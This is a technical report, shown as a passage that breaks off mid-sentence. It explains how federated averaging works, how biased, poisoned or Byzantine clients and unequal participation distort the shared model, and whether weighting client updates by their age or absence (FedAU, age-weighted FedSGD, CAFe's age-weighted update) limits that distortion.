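# Biased and adversarial clients in federated learning, and whether weighting updates by age limits the damage

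## How federated averaging works and how a client can distort it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays scattered across many devices or organisations. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server averages these changes to update the model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced both the term and the standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material for keyboards and photo apps, but much of it is too private to upload. For organisations, *SPEAR++* (2025) lists privacy laws such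 as the EU's GDPR among the obstacles to pooling data.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system that uses the method and has about 10 million active phones a day. One of its models, which predicts the next word on a keyboard, was trained in 3,000 rounds over five days on data from 1.5 million users.

In federated averaging, the server averages clients' updates without seeing the data behind them, so a client with odd or corrupted data can distort the shared model. Liyanaarachchi, Thilakarathna and Ulukus (2024), in *CAFe*, proposed giving more weight to clients that have not contributed for a while, and reported that this helps against biased or adversarial clients. Judging that proposal requires knowing where a client's influence on the average comes from.

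### One round of averaging

A round of FedAvg has four steps.

1. The server broadcasts the current model, $w_t$, to the clients in the round.
2. Each client $k$ trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes, and ends with a local model $w_t^k$.
3. Each client uploads its update, the difference $u_k = w_t^k - w_t$.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the updates it received and adds it to the model.

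With $S_t$ for the set of clients whose updates arrive in round $t$, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,u_k, \qquad p_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k = 1.$$

The server chooses the weights $p_k$. In *Scheduling and Aggregation Design for Asynchronous Federated Learning over Wireless Networks*, Hu, Chen and Larsson (2022) define FedAvg with $p_k$ equal to the client's share of the training examples used for that round's updates. Other versions give every client the same weight.

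If each client took only a single gradient step on all its data, averaging the local models would be the same as averaging the gradients. FedAvg lets clients take many steps first, because uploading is slow compared with computing on a modern phone. McMahan and colleagues tested this on a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they shuffled the images evenly among 100 clients, the extra local steps cut the rounds needed for 99% accuracy from 626 to 20. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the same settings cut the count from 483 to 229, a much smaller gain. Local training moves each copy of the model towards its own client's data, so the more the datasets differ, the more the copies differ when the server averages them.

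### One unusual client in five

Suppose the model is a single number, $w$, which starts at 0. Client $k$ has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - c_k)^2$, where $c_k$ is the value that fits its data best, and trains until $w = c_k$. Four clients have $c_k = 2$, and the fifth has $c_k = 12$.

In the first round the updates are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. With equal weights their average is 4, so the model moves to 4 instead of the 2 it would have reached with only the first four clients. More rounds do not correct this. Starting from 4, the four ordinary clients each send −2 and the fifth sends +8, so the average is zero and the model stays at 4.

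The value 4 minimises the average loss over all five clients, so training has worked as intended if the fifth client's data are genuine and it should have a fifth of the total weight. The result is distorted if the 12 comes from faulty or falsified data, or if the fifth client has more weight than it should.

The same arithmetic covers any group of clients $G$. If the group holds a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight, then

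$$\text{average} = \bar u_{\text{rest}} + \alpha\,(\bar u_G - \bar u_{\text{rest}}),$$

where each $\bar u$ is a weighted mean within its group. In the example this gives $2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 4$. The group's pull is the product of its weight and its distance from everyone else. Reweighting clients changes only $\alpha$. A robust aggregator, such as a median, limits how much an extreme update can gain from its distance. In a real network the equation holds for each parameter separately, though accuracy need not fall in proportion.

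### Biased, poisoned and Byzantine clients

Troublesome clients differ in how much of the process they, or whoever controls them, can change.

A biased client follows the protocol, but its data is far from the overall distribution, so its update is unusual only to the extent that its data is. The client might be a phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect.

A poisoned client also runs the normal training code, but somebody has deliberately corrupted its training data, often the labels. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who swap particular labels to cause particular mistakes from those who shuffle labels at random. They also describe attacks that leave every label correct but make imperceptible changes to the examples. In all these cases the attacker influences the update only through the data, so ordinary training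 on some dataset could produce the same update.

A Byzantine client has no such limit. The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that can produce any output when it fails. Such a client can skip training and send whatever vector does the most harm. In the example, it could send 1,000 where its data would have given 12. If it knows roughly what the honest clients are sending, it can also imitate the size and spread of their updates, which makes it hard to detect.

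*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, observes that poisoned data always produce an altered update, so a defence that holds against Byzantine clients also covers poisoned ones. The survey conjectures that direct control of updates is strictly more powerful than data poisoning, but reports no formal statement of this. It also notes that an attacker may be able to corrupt data on many more clients than those whose updates it can tamper with directly. Data poisoning can therefore be the bigger problem even if it is the weaker attack.

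The terms "biased" and "poisoned" describe why a client's update is distorted, but the server receives only the update. A biased client and a poisoned client can send the same update, and any rule that uses only the updates must then treat them alike, even if the biased client's data represents a legitimate minority of users.

### Why the server cannot just look

Inspecting the training data to catch a distorted update would defeat the purpose of federated learning, which is to keep that data private. Bonawitz and colleagues report that even the engineers who build the models develop them on stand-in data, such as Wikipedia text in place of what people type on their phones.

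The server could inspect the updates, but they can reveal the data used to compute them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give a simple example in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Many language models have at least one parameter per vocabulary word that changes only when the word occurs in the training text, so the non-zero entries of an update effectively list the words the user has typed. More general attacks search for inputs that would reproduce an observed gradient, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that they have been extended from single examples to large batches and text. It is less clear how dangerous these attacks are in ordinary use. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) points to a gap between controlled demonstrations and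 realistic deployments.

Secure aggregation closes off this route. It is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates and no further information about any one of them. In the simplest version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 2 and 12 and agree on 7, the server receives 9 and 5, and the total is still 14. (The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large number, so that the masked values look random.)

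Weighted averages can still be computed under secure aggregation. Each client can multiply its update by its number of examples before masking it, and weights based on attendance could in principle work the same way, with the server telling each client its multiplier. But the protocol cannot make a dishonest client apply the multiplier. Robust aggregators are harder to combine with secure aggregation because the usual ones need each client's unmasked update, and *CQSA* (2026) gives this as the reason the two are incompatible.

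### Weight share and head count

The fraction $\alpha$ in the equation above is the group's weight share, meaning its part of the total averaging weight. This can differ greatly from the group's share of the number of clients.

Data volume is one reason. If the four ordinary clients in the example have 100 training examples each and the fifth has 400, weighting by examples gives the fifth client half the weight, and the model now settles at 7.

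A client's influence also depends on its participation rate, the fraction of rounds in which its update reaches the server in time. For example, if 20 clients have equal weights, and four biased ones report in every round while the other sixteen each report in one round out of four, a typical round averages eight updates, four of them from the biased group. A fifth of the clients then holds about half the weight without any client cheating.

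Some clients in real systems take part in training more often than others. Google's phones train only while charging and on an unmetered network, which most people in some countries rarely have. Bonawitz and colleagues listed this as a possible source of bias, though they had not seen it cause problems in practice. Participation can also correlate with the data a phone holds. McMahan and colleagues mention that speakers of American and British English are likely to charge their phones at different times.

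### Rounds with a deadline, and training without rounds

In synchronous training, every client in a round starts from the same version of the model, and the server waits for the results before moving on. If it waited for every client, each round would last as long as the slowest one took, so practical systems set a deadline. Google's server picked a few hundred phones per round. It invited 130% of the number it needed, because 6% to 10% dropped out and it ignored stragglers. If too few phones reported in time, it abandoned the round.

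Liyanaarachchi and colleagues reduce this to two settings, a deadline $T$ and a minimum number of clients $M$. If at least $M$ clients respond by time $T$, the server averages everything it has received:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{k \in S_t} g_k(w_t),$$

where $g_k(w_t)$ is client $k$'s gradient at the current model and $\eta_t$ is the step size. If fewer respond, the round fails: the server discards the updates and broadcasts the same model again. They call this the M-client update (MCU). Setting $M = 1$ wastes the least computation in their analysis, which assumes equally fast clients. With clients of unequal speed, they warn, it lets the fast ones dominate, and that is especially damaging if the fast ones have bad data.

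In asynchronous training, each client fetches the latest model, trains at its own pace and uploads its update when it finishes, so clients no longer all start from the same model. In the fully asynchronous form, the server applies each update as it arrives. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, argue that asynchronous training scales better. In their synchronous runs, increasing the number of clients training at a time from 100 to 1,000 cut the number of rounds by less than half. But applying updates one at a time rules out secure aggregation, which hides each update by combining it with others. Their method, FedBuff, therefore collects a small batch of updates, typically ten, before each change to the model.

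Removing the deadline keeps slow clients in training but does not give them equal influence. A client that trains five times as fast can upload five times as often. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this biases the model towards the fast clients' data, and that collecting updates in a buffer does not remove the bias.

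### Two quantities called age

Papers on federated learning use "age" for two different things.

A client's age is the time, or number of rounds, since the server last used one of its updates. The age-weighted update, the proposal this report examines, gives a returning client more weight the higher its age.

*FedStaleWeight* (2024) defines an update's staleness as $n - n'$, where $n'$ is the model version the client trained on and $n$ is the version the server has reached. Hu and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the "age of local update", which is the time since the device last received a new model. In a footnote, they distinguish this from the time since the device last took part.

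The two numbers are easy to confuse because they coincide in some systems. If an asynchronous client downloads a new model right after each upload and trains without a break, the time since its last contribution is also the time since its last download. The two differ when a client goes away and downloads a new model on its return. The timeline below follows one client through six successful synchronous rounds, with client age counted just before the server averages.

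| Round | Model version sent out | What the client does | Client age (rounds) | Staleness of its update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Trains and reports in time | first contribution | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Offline | 1 | no update |
| 3 | 3 | Offline | 2 | no update |
| 4 | 4 | Trains but misses the deadline | 3 | late, discarded |
| 5 | 5 | Offline | 4 | no update |
| 6 | 6 | Trains on version 6 and reports in time | 5 | 0 |

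In round 6 the client has been absent for longer than ever before, yet its update comes from the newest model. If the server had kept the late work from round 4 and used that in round 6 instead, the client age would still be 5, but the staleness would be 2.

Two apparently opposite rules can therefore both make sense. Most asynchronous methods reduce an update's weight as its version gap grows, according to *FedPSA* (2026), because the model has changed since the client trained. The age-weighted update raises the weight of a long-absent client, but in a synchronous round that client trains on the current model, so its update is not stale.

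Weighting updates by client age makes clients less anonymous, because the server has to recognise a client when it comes back. Plain FedAvg works without identifying who sent an update, and Google designed its phone system so that devices could take part anonymously.

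## Skewed data and unequal participation: weights that restore one vote per client

Skewed data can lower a model's accuracy even when every client takes part in every round with the same weight. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. ("Non-IID", the usual label for skewed data, means that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one distribution.) They divided each of three datasets equally among ten clients. The datasets were handwritten digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and recordings of spoken keywords, each with ten classes. In the mildest version, every client received a random mix of all ten classes. In the harsher versions, each client held only two classes or only one. The server averaged the updates from all ten clients in every round.

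With the random mix, federated averaging was nearly as accurate as ordinary training on the pooled data (82.6% against 84.1% on the photographs). With skewed data, it was much less accurate. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, with ranges covering different batch sizes and numbers of local passes.

| Data held by each client | Digits | Photographs | Spoken keywords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
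| Two classes | 1.8 to 2.4 | 14.5 to 15.6 | 12.2 to 15.1 |
| One class | 6.5 to 11.3 | 37.1 to 51.3 | 43.6 to 54.5 |

Accuracy fell about as much when clients made one pass over their data per round as when they made five. It fell even when Zhao and colleagues started with a photo classifier trained on pooled data and continued training it with federated averaging on skewed data.

### Weight divergence

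To explain the loss, Zhao and colleagues compared the parameters of the federated model with those of a centrally trained model that started from the same point. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the central training method here:

$$\text{weight divergence} = \frac{\lVert w^{\text{FedAvg}} - w^{\text{SGD}}\rVert}{\lVert w^{\text{SGD}}\rVert}.$$

They proved an upper bound on the numerator. After each averaging step, the bound consists of the gap left over from the previous round, multiplied by a factor of at least 1, plus a new gap that grows with the distance between each client's class mix and the overall mix. For client $k$ and $C$ classes, that distance is

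$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \left| p^{(k)}(y=i) - p(y=i) \right|,$$

where $p^{(k)}(y=i)$ is the share of class $i$ in the client's data and $p(y=i)$ is its share overall. They call this the earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes, a client with a perfect mix has distance 0. A client with two classes has $2 \times 0.4 + 8 \times 0.1 = 1.6$, and a client with one class has $0.9 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.8$. The new gap vanishes if clients take only a single step between averages.

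Most of the accuracy loss occurs near the largest distances. On the photographs, accuracy went from 81.0% at distance 0 to 78.2% at 1.08, 69.1% at 1.62 and 44.0% at 1.8. A small correction can therefore help a lot. Zhao and colleagues gave every client a common set of examples from all classes, and with 5% shared data, accuracy on the photographs rose by about 30 points. However, the server must have such data and send it to every client.

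These splits are a worst case. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) call a split with two labels per client "pathological" in their survey, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*. They also warn that results on handwritten digits can overstate how well a method will do elsewhere, because the digits are easy to tell apart. Real clients differ in less tidy ways. In one dataset that groups handwriting by writer, people have their own writing styles and contribute very different amounts of data.

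Some recent methods counter skew by changing the averaging weights. *FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026) has the server test each returned model on a small, class-balanced dataset that it holds, then weight the model by the inverse of its loss. A model with loss 0.5 gets four times the weight of a model with loss 2. The paper reports up to 7.6% higher accuracy than the methods it compares against on CIFAR-10 under extreme skew. But a client with genuine examples of a single rare class will probably score badly on the balanced test and lose weight, even if no other client has such examples.

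In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each client already had one vote, so weighting clients by how often they participated could not have recovered the lost accuracy. Unequal participation adds a separate error.

### Why frequent clients count for more

Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, worked out which objective a server minimises when clients attend at different rates. The objective they want gives each of the $N$ clients one vote:

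$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F_n(x),$$

where $x$ is the model and $F_n$ is the loss on client $n$'s data. (A server that prefers to count clients by data volume can build that into $F_n$.) In each round the server updates the model by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \omega_n \Delta_t^n,$$

where $\Delta_t^n$ is the client's update, or zero if the client is absent, $\omega_n$ is its weight and $\eta$ is the server's step size. The server divides by the number of all clients, present or not.

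Their Theorem 1 assumes that client $n$ takes part in each round with probability $p_n$, independently of other rounds and other clients. If the weights stay fixed and the steps are small enough, training minimises

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \omega_n p_n F_n(x), \qquad P = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \omega_n p_n.$$

The theorem guarantees that the average squared gradient of $h$ becomes as small as desired, which for a neural network may not mean the lowest possible loss. Client $n$ participates in a fraction $p_n$ of rounds, so its expected contribution to a round is $p_n\omega_n$ times its update. With equal weights, a client counts in proportion to $p_n$. If $\omega_n = 1/p_n$, the product is 1 for every client and $h$ becomes $f$. The weight $1/p_n$ is also the average interval between the client's participations, so a client that participates in a tenth of rounds does so every ten rounds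 on average.

Two clients have the simple one-number losses used earlier. Client A fits the value 12 and participates with probability 0.9. Client B fits the value 2 and participates with probability 0.1. One vote per client would put the model at 7, but weighting every received update equally puts it at $0.9 \times 12 + 0.1 \times 2 = 11$. The corrected weights, $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ for A and $1/0.1 = 10$ for B, bring the model back to 7 on average.

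The correction depends on what the server divides by. Many systems divide by the number of respondents, or rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 in every round. The table shows both cases for the same two clients.

| Weights | How the server scales them | A's share of total weight | Model settles near |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Divides by all clients | 90% | 11 |
| Equal | Divides by respondents | 94% | 11.4 |
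| $1/p_n$ | Divides by all clients | 50% | 7 |
| $1/p_n$ | Rescales to sum to 1 in each round | 90% | 11 |

Client A is the only client to report in 81% of rounds. In those rounds, rescaling gives it all the weight, however small its multiplier, which in this example undoes the correction completely. The problem shrinks when many clients report in each round, because the sum of their weights then changes little between rounds.

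### Estimating the weight from attendance

The server usually does not know $p_n$, which may also change over time. Wang and Ji's algorithm, FedAU, estimates $1/p_n$ during training from the intervals between a client's participations. Each client keeps three numbers: its current weight, the number of completed intervals and the length of the current interval. The weight starts at 1. When an interval ends, the client updates a running average of interval lengths, which becomes the new weight. The calculation uses only past rounds, so a client's participation in the current round does not affect its weight for that round.

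A client that happens to be absent for a long time early on, when its participation record is still short, would return with a huge weight, and a single noisy update from it could distort the model. FedAU therefore sets a cutoff of $K$ rounds. After $K$ rounds of absence, the client records an interval of length $K$ and restarts its count.

Suppose a client's first two intervals were 4 and 12 rounds, giving it a weight of 8, and it then reports after 200 rounds. Without a cutoff, its new weight is $(4 + 12 + 200)/3 = 72$. With a cutoff of $K = 50$, the absence counts as four intervals of 50, and the weight is $(4 + 12 + 4 \times 50)/6 = 36$. The cutoff makes the weight steadier, but if the client keeps participating this rarely, it will get less than a full vote.

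For a client with a constant attendance probability $p$, the cut-off average tends to $(1 - (1-p)^K)/p$, which gives the client $1 - (1-p)^K$ of a vote. With $K = 50$, a client that attends 10% of rounds gets 99.5% of a vote. A client that attends 2% of rounds gets 64%, and one that attends 0.1% gets 5%.

Wang and Ji bound the average squared relative error of the weights over $T$ rounds by a constant times the sum of two terms. The first, $K(\log T)/T$, reflects variance and grows with $K$ because longer intervals leave fewer samples to average. The second, the average of $(1-p_n)^{2K}$ over all clients, reflects bias and falls exponentially as $K$ rises. If $K$ grows in proportion to $\log T$, both terms go to zero, and FedAU converges to the intended objective without knowing any client's participation rate in advance.

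Even with exact weights, a few very rare clients can slow training for everyone, because their updates arrive seldom and carry large weights. The leading error terms in the convergence bound grow with the square root of the average of $1/p_n$.

### How much accuracy the correction recovers

Wang and Ji simulated 250 clients with strongly skewed image data. They tied attendance to the data, so that clients holding more of certain classes took part more often. The average attendance rate was 10% and the minimum 2%. They tuned the step sizes separately for each method. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, when attendance was independent from round to round:

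| Method | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average of respondents | 87.2 | 74.1 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| FedAU, $K = 50$ | 89.6 | 77.3 | 52.1 | 62.7 |
| Exact weights $1/p_n$ | 88.4 | 77.0 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| FedVarp (stores every client's last update) | 88.9 | 77.9 | 49.2 | 62.0 |

FedAU gained between 2.4 and 6.1 points over plain averaging. FedVarp did slightly better on CIFAR-10, but needs 250 times the memory here.

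Wang and Ji explain that an estimate can work better than the true probability because a client's actual participation can differ from its expected participation. Over 10,000 rounds, a client with a 2% participation rate will typically take part between about 170 and 230 times. The weight that would equalise its actual contribution therefore lies between 44 and 58, whereas $1/p_n$ is always 50.

If unequal attendance causes the loss, the correction should help more when attendance is more unequal, and on CIFAR-10 it did. FedAU's lead over plain averaging was 4.6 points when attendance was most unequal and 1.2 points when it was least unequal. FedAU also led by about 3 points when attendance followed a fixed 100-round cycle, like that of phones charging at night, although the convergence proof does not cover this case. The standard deviation of accuracy across clients fell from 13.3 to 9.5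 points on training data, but only from 11.6 to 11.2 on test data.

The cutoff mattered most when Wang and Ji removed the 2% minimum, so that some clients almost never took part. With average attendance still at 10%, training with exact weights reached only 14.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, while FedAU reached 75.9%. When average attendance fell to 0.1%, accuracy was 45.6% with FedAU and 26.8% with plain averaging. Wang and Ji kept the step sizes they had tuned for the milder setting, so smaller steps might have prevented some of the failures. Still, the results are strong evidence against giving rare clients their full theoretical weight. FedAU does well in the hardest cases partly because its cutoff keeps rare clients below that weight, so it does not restore one vote per client.

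### Weighting by the latest absence

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Age-of-Information Weighting in Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, use a client's age directly. Their setting is a wireless network with fewer channels than devices, so that the server picks a random subset in each round. A device's age $A_n$ is 1 if it was in the previous round's subset, and otherwise goes up by 1 per round. The server multiplies each selected device's gradient by

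$$\omega_n = \frac{A_n\,|S_t|}{\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i},$$

where $|S_t|$ is the number of devices in the round. If four devices with equal amounts of data have ages 1, 1, 1 and 7, their multipliers are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8, and the returning device holds 70% of the weight in that round. They call the method age-weighted FedSGD, since each device sends one gradient instead of training for several steps. The age-weighted update of Liyanaarachchi and colleagues also raises weight with age, but puts a ceiling on it.

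Age weighting is closely related to FedAU's weighting. Over a long run, a client's ages at the rounds in which it contributes add up to the number of rounds that have passed, whether it contributed 10 times or 1,000. Before rescaling, age weighting therefore also gives every client one vote. But its weights vary much more, because it uses only the latest interval between contributions, while FedAU uses the average. A client that participates in 10% of rounds returns with an average age of 10 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. Wang and colleagues found performance "highly sensitive" to age and suggest that other formulas might work better. Their formula also rescales the weights in each round, which weakens the correction when few devices respond.

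Wang and colleagues consider a somewhat different error from Wang and Ji. When the server picks devices at random, no device need be over-represented in the long run, but the devices selected in any one round can have a lopsided mix of classes. Wang and colleagues define the error in a round as the gap between the gradient from the selected devices and the gradient from all of them. They prove a bound on weight divergence that depends on the running sum of these errors and amplifies the early ones. Because errors in opposite directions cancel in this sum, and a device that contributed in the last round has already moved the model in its direction, they give that device less weight now and give more to devices that have not contributed recently.

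In a test on handwritten digits with ten devices, five channels and skewed data, weight divergence kept growing under ordinary training but stayed roughly level with age weighting. In a CIFAR-10 test, each of ten devices held a single class, as in the harshest split of Zhao and colleagues, and the model learned faster with age weighting than without it, given the same device selections. Age weighting helps more when fewer devices get through. In a CIFAR-100 test with 50 devices and 20 channels, the improvement was small when 98% of selected devices sent their gradients successfully and clear when only 65% did. If every device takes part in every round, all ages are 1 and age weighting has no effect.

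A server can also try to even out participation directly. *Balancing Client Participation in Federated Learning Using AoI* (Javani and Wang, 2025) describes a scheme in which each client decides whether to take part, with a probability that depends on its age. This avoids large weights, but it can only help with clients that can report when their turn comes. Wang and Ji designed FedAU for cases where the server cannot control participation.

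### What equal votes leave in place

None of these attendance-based rules depends on what an update contains. At best, they make a group's share of the weight equal to its share of the clients. In the earlier example of 20 clients, the four biased ones held about half the weight because they reported four times as often as the rest. If biased clients fit the value 12 and the rest fit 2, the model settles near 7. Weights of $1/p_n$ cut the biased group's share to 20%, which moves the model only to 4. If twelve of the 20 clients were biased, even perfect weights would leave them with 60% of the total weight.

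The correction can also work in the biased group's favour. Suppose the four biased clients report in one round out of four and the other sixteen report in every round. Under the rule that divides by all clients, equal weights give the biased group 1/17 of the total, or 6%, and the model settles near 2.6. Restoring equal votes raises the group's share to 20% and moves the model to 4. This is right if the group is a legitimate minority with slow phones but harmful if its labels are corrupt, and the server cannot tell which is true from attendance records. Some clients may also slow down on purpose to gain weight. Wang and Ji tested FedAU on skewed data but not on corrupted data, so their gains are little evidence of how it behaves under attack.

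It is also hard to give clients equal votes when they rarely return. Wang and Ji cite a proof that if each client takes part only once, no algorithm can converge to the objective that gives each client one vote without extra information. They suggest pooling the participation records of similar clients, such as phones of the same model in the same region.

FedAU's compatibility with secure aggregation creates a further weakness. Each client computes its own weight and applies it before uploading, so the server has to trust the multiplier. With $K = 50$, an honest weight can never exceed 50. A client that participates in every round should use a weight of 1. If it uses 50 instead, it counts as 50 clients, which is about 17% of the total weight among 250 clients. A Byzantine client could do this, but a poisoned client would not, because it runs the normal code.

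A Byzantine client can inflate its update under plain averaging too, but FedAU makes the inflation harder to catch because any limit on update size has to allow for honest clients that rarely participate. Their updates may be dozens of times larger than usual. A server that sees individual updates can avoid this problem by computing the weights itself from its attendance log, as in age-weighted FedSGD, and applying them after checking each update's size. However, it then gives up secure aggregation and the clients' anonymity.

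## The age-weighted update tested against fast, biased clients

In May 2024, Liyanaarachchi and colleagues tested the age-weighted update (AWU) on clients with bad data. They made the clients with the worst data the fastest, which is a hard case for plain averaging. Plain averaging did somewhat better than AWU while these clients were few, but AWU did much better once they made up 15% of all clients.

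The rule came from work on a different problem, which was how long a server should wait for its clients and how many responses it should require.

### The deadline, the minimum and the average age

In the CAFe model, the server sends the current model to all $N$ clients at the start of every round. A client's total time for downloading, training and uploading follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$. The rate is the same for every client, and each client draws a new time in each round. A client therefore meets the deadline $T$ with probability

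$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The simulations use $\lambda = 1$, so a response takes one unit of time on average. With $T = 0.5$, about 39 of 100 clients respond in a typical round.

Under the M-client update (MCU), a round fails if fewer than $M$ clients meet the deadline. A longer deadline or a smaller $M$ makes failure less likely, but a longer deadline slows every round, and a smaller $M$ can let a few clients determine an update. For each successful update, Liyanaarachchi and colleagues measure the number of rounds the server has to run and the client time spent on work the server never uses. For a fixed deadline, both are lowest at $M = 1$.

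They also track each client's age. When the server uses a client's update, the client's age drops to $T$ and not to zero, because the client began its work from a model that the server sent out $T$ earlier. The age then rises with time until the client's next successful contribution. If that comes $R$ rounds later, the age has climbed from $T$ to $(R+1)T$. Averaging over all such gaps, with long gaps counting for more because they last longer, gives

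$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = T + \frac{T\,\mathbb{E}[R^2]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[R]} = \frac{T}{2} + \frac{T}{\pi}, \qquad \pi = p\,\Pr(\tilde n \ge M-1).$$

Here $\tilde n$ is the number of other clients that respond in time, and $\pi$ is the probability that a given client responds in a round that succeeds. With 100 clients, $T = 0.5$ and $M = 1$, the average age is about 1.5 units of time, or three rounds. Raising $M$ to 40 makes about half the rounds fail and increases the average age to about 2.6 units.

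### How the bound ties age to convergence

The main theorem in *CAFe* limits how far the model's expected loss can be from the lowest possible loss, $F^*$, after $t$ rounds of MCU:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_t)] - F^* \le \frac{L}{2L + \mu s t}\left(\frac{4L\Gamma + 2\sigma^2/M}{\mu} + (L + \mu s)\,\varepsilon_1\right).$$

$L$ and $\mu$ are upper and lower limits on the curvature of the clients' losses, $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in their gradients, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the squared distance between the starting model and the best one. $\Gamma$ measures skew. It is the gap between the lowest loss a shared model can reach and the average of the lowest losses the clients could reach separately. The remaining symbol, $s$, is the probability that a round succeeds. (The paper writes it as a longer sum, which simplifies to this.)

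Age first appears in a corollary, which replaces each respondent's weight in the average, $1/|S_t|$, with its smallest possible value, $1/N$, where $|S_t|$ is the number of respondents. This turns $s$ into the smaller number $\pi$. Since $T/\pi$ is roughly the average age, the bound then shrinks in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[\Delta]/(Tt)$, so a lower average age gives a stronger guarantee.

The corollary is correct, but the replacement makes the bound much looser. With 100 clients and $M = 1$, a round is almost certain to succeed at any deadline of 0.1 or more. The theorem itself therefore guarantees nearly the same progress per round at $T = 0.1$ as at $T = 2$, although the average age is 11 rounds at $T = 0.1$ and only 1.7 at $T = 2$.

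In a simulation with one digit per client, Liyanaarachchi and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the deadline lengthened and age fell, which they take as support for the corollary. But a longer deadline also lets more clients into each average, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of having more respondents. Only about ten clients meet a deadline of 0.1, too few to cover ten digits evenly, while about 86 meet a deadline of 2.

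The bound offers no guarantee for AWU. It covers plain averaging with equally fast clients, but the experiment below has unequal weights and speeds. It also requires losses with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. At $M = 1$, the same clients respond in the same rounds under either rule, so AWU does not lower any client's age, and any benefit has to come from the weights.

### What the formula does

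Liyanaarachchi and colleagues recommend $M = 1$ for equally fast clients. This setting generally gave the highest accuracy when each client held three digits. A larger $M$ sometimes did better when every client had a random mix of all ten digits, but only by about a percentage point.

For clients of unequal speed they suggest a larger $M$, at the cost of more failed rounds. AWU is meant to avoid that cost. It keeps $M = 1$ and gives a client more weight the longer it has been away:

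$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{k \in S_t} v_k\, g_k(w_t), \qquad v_k = \frac{Q(\Delta_k)}{\sum_{i \in S_t} Q(\Delta_i)},$$

where $g_k(w_t)$ is client $k$'s gradient, $v_k$ is its share of the round's total weight, $\Delta_k$ is its age, and $Q$ is any positive, increasing function with an upper limit. The paper gives two reasons for the rule. While a client is absent, the model tends to drift away from what suits that client's data. And a client that contributes all the time pulls the model towards its own data, which does harm if the data is bad or the client is hostile.

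The experiment gives a client of age $x$ rounds the weight $Q(x) = (\min\{x, 10\})^2$. Suppose five clients respond, two of them biased with an age of 1 and three ordinary with ages of 1, 2 and 4. Their weights are 1, 1, 1, 4 and 16. The biased pair would have 40% of the weight in a plain average, but has $2/23$, or 9%, under AWU. Because of the cap, a client returning after 200 rounds gets a weight of 100, the same as one returning after ten.

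Before rescaling, weighting by age itself would give every client one vote, and squaring the age goes further. Ignoring the cap, a client that responds with probability $p$ has an average influence per round of

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{2}{p} - 1.$$

A client's influence is 1 if it always responds and 3 if it responds half the time. AWU thus favours slower clients, up to a point. With the cap at 10, influence peaks at about 6 for a client that responds in one round out of six, then falls to just under 1 for one that responds in one round out of 100.

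### The experiment with copied zeros

The test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 clients and a small four-layer network. Training lasted 1,000 rounds with $T = 0.5$. Each ordinary client held examples of a single digit from 1 to 9. Each biased client held a few images of the digit 0, copied until its dataset was as large as the others'. The biased clients responded in every round, while the ordinary clients had random response times.

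The accuracies in the table come from the paper, but the weight shares come from a separate calculation, shown below the table, that uses the response rates.

| Biased clients | MCU accuracy | AWU accuracy | Biased clients' weight under MCU | Biased clients' weight under AWU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.812 | 0.744 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.788 | 0.762 | 22% | 2.8% |
| 15% | 0.488 | 0.734 | 31% | 4.3% |
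| 20% | 0.46 | 0.747 | 39% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.668 | 52% | 9.9% |

In the last row, an ordinary client responds with probability $1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 0.393$, so the 70 ordinary clients supply about 27.5 updates per round, while the 30 biased clients supply 30. MCU counts every update equally, so the biased group gets $30/57.5$, or 52%, of the total weight.

Under AWU, a biased client contributed in the previous round, so its age is 1 and its weight is 1. An ordinary client that responds has an average weight of

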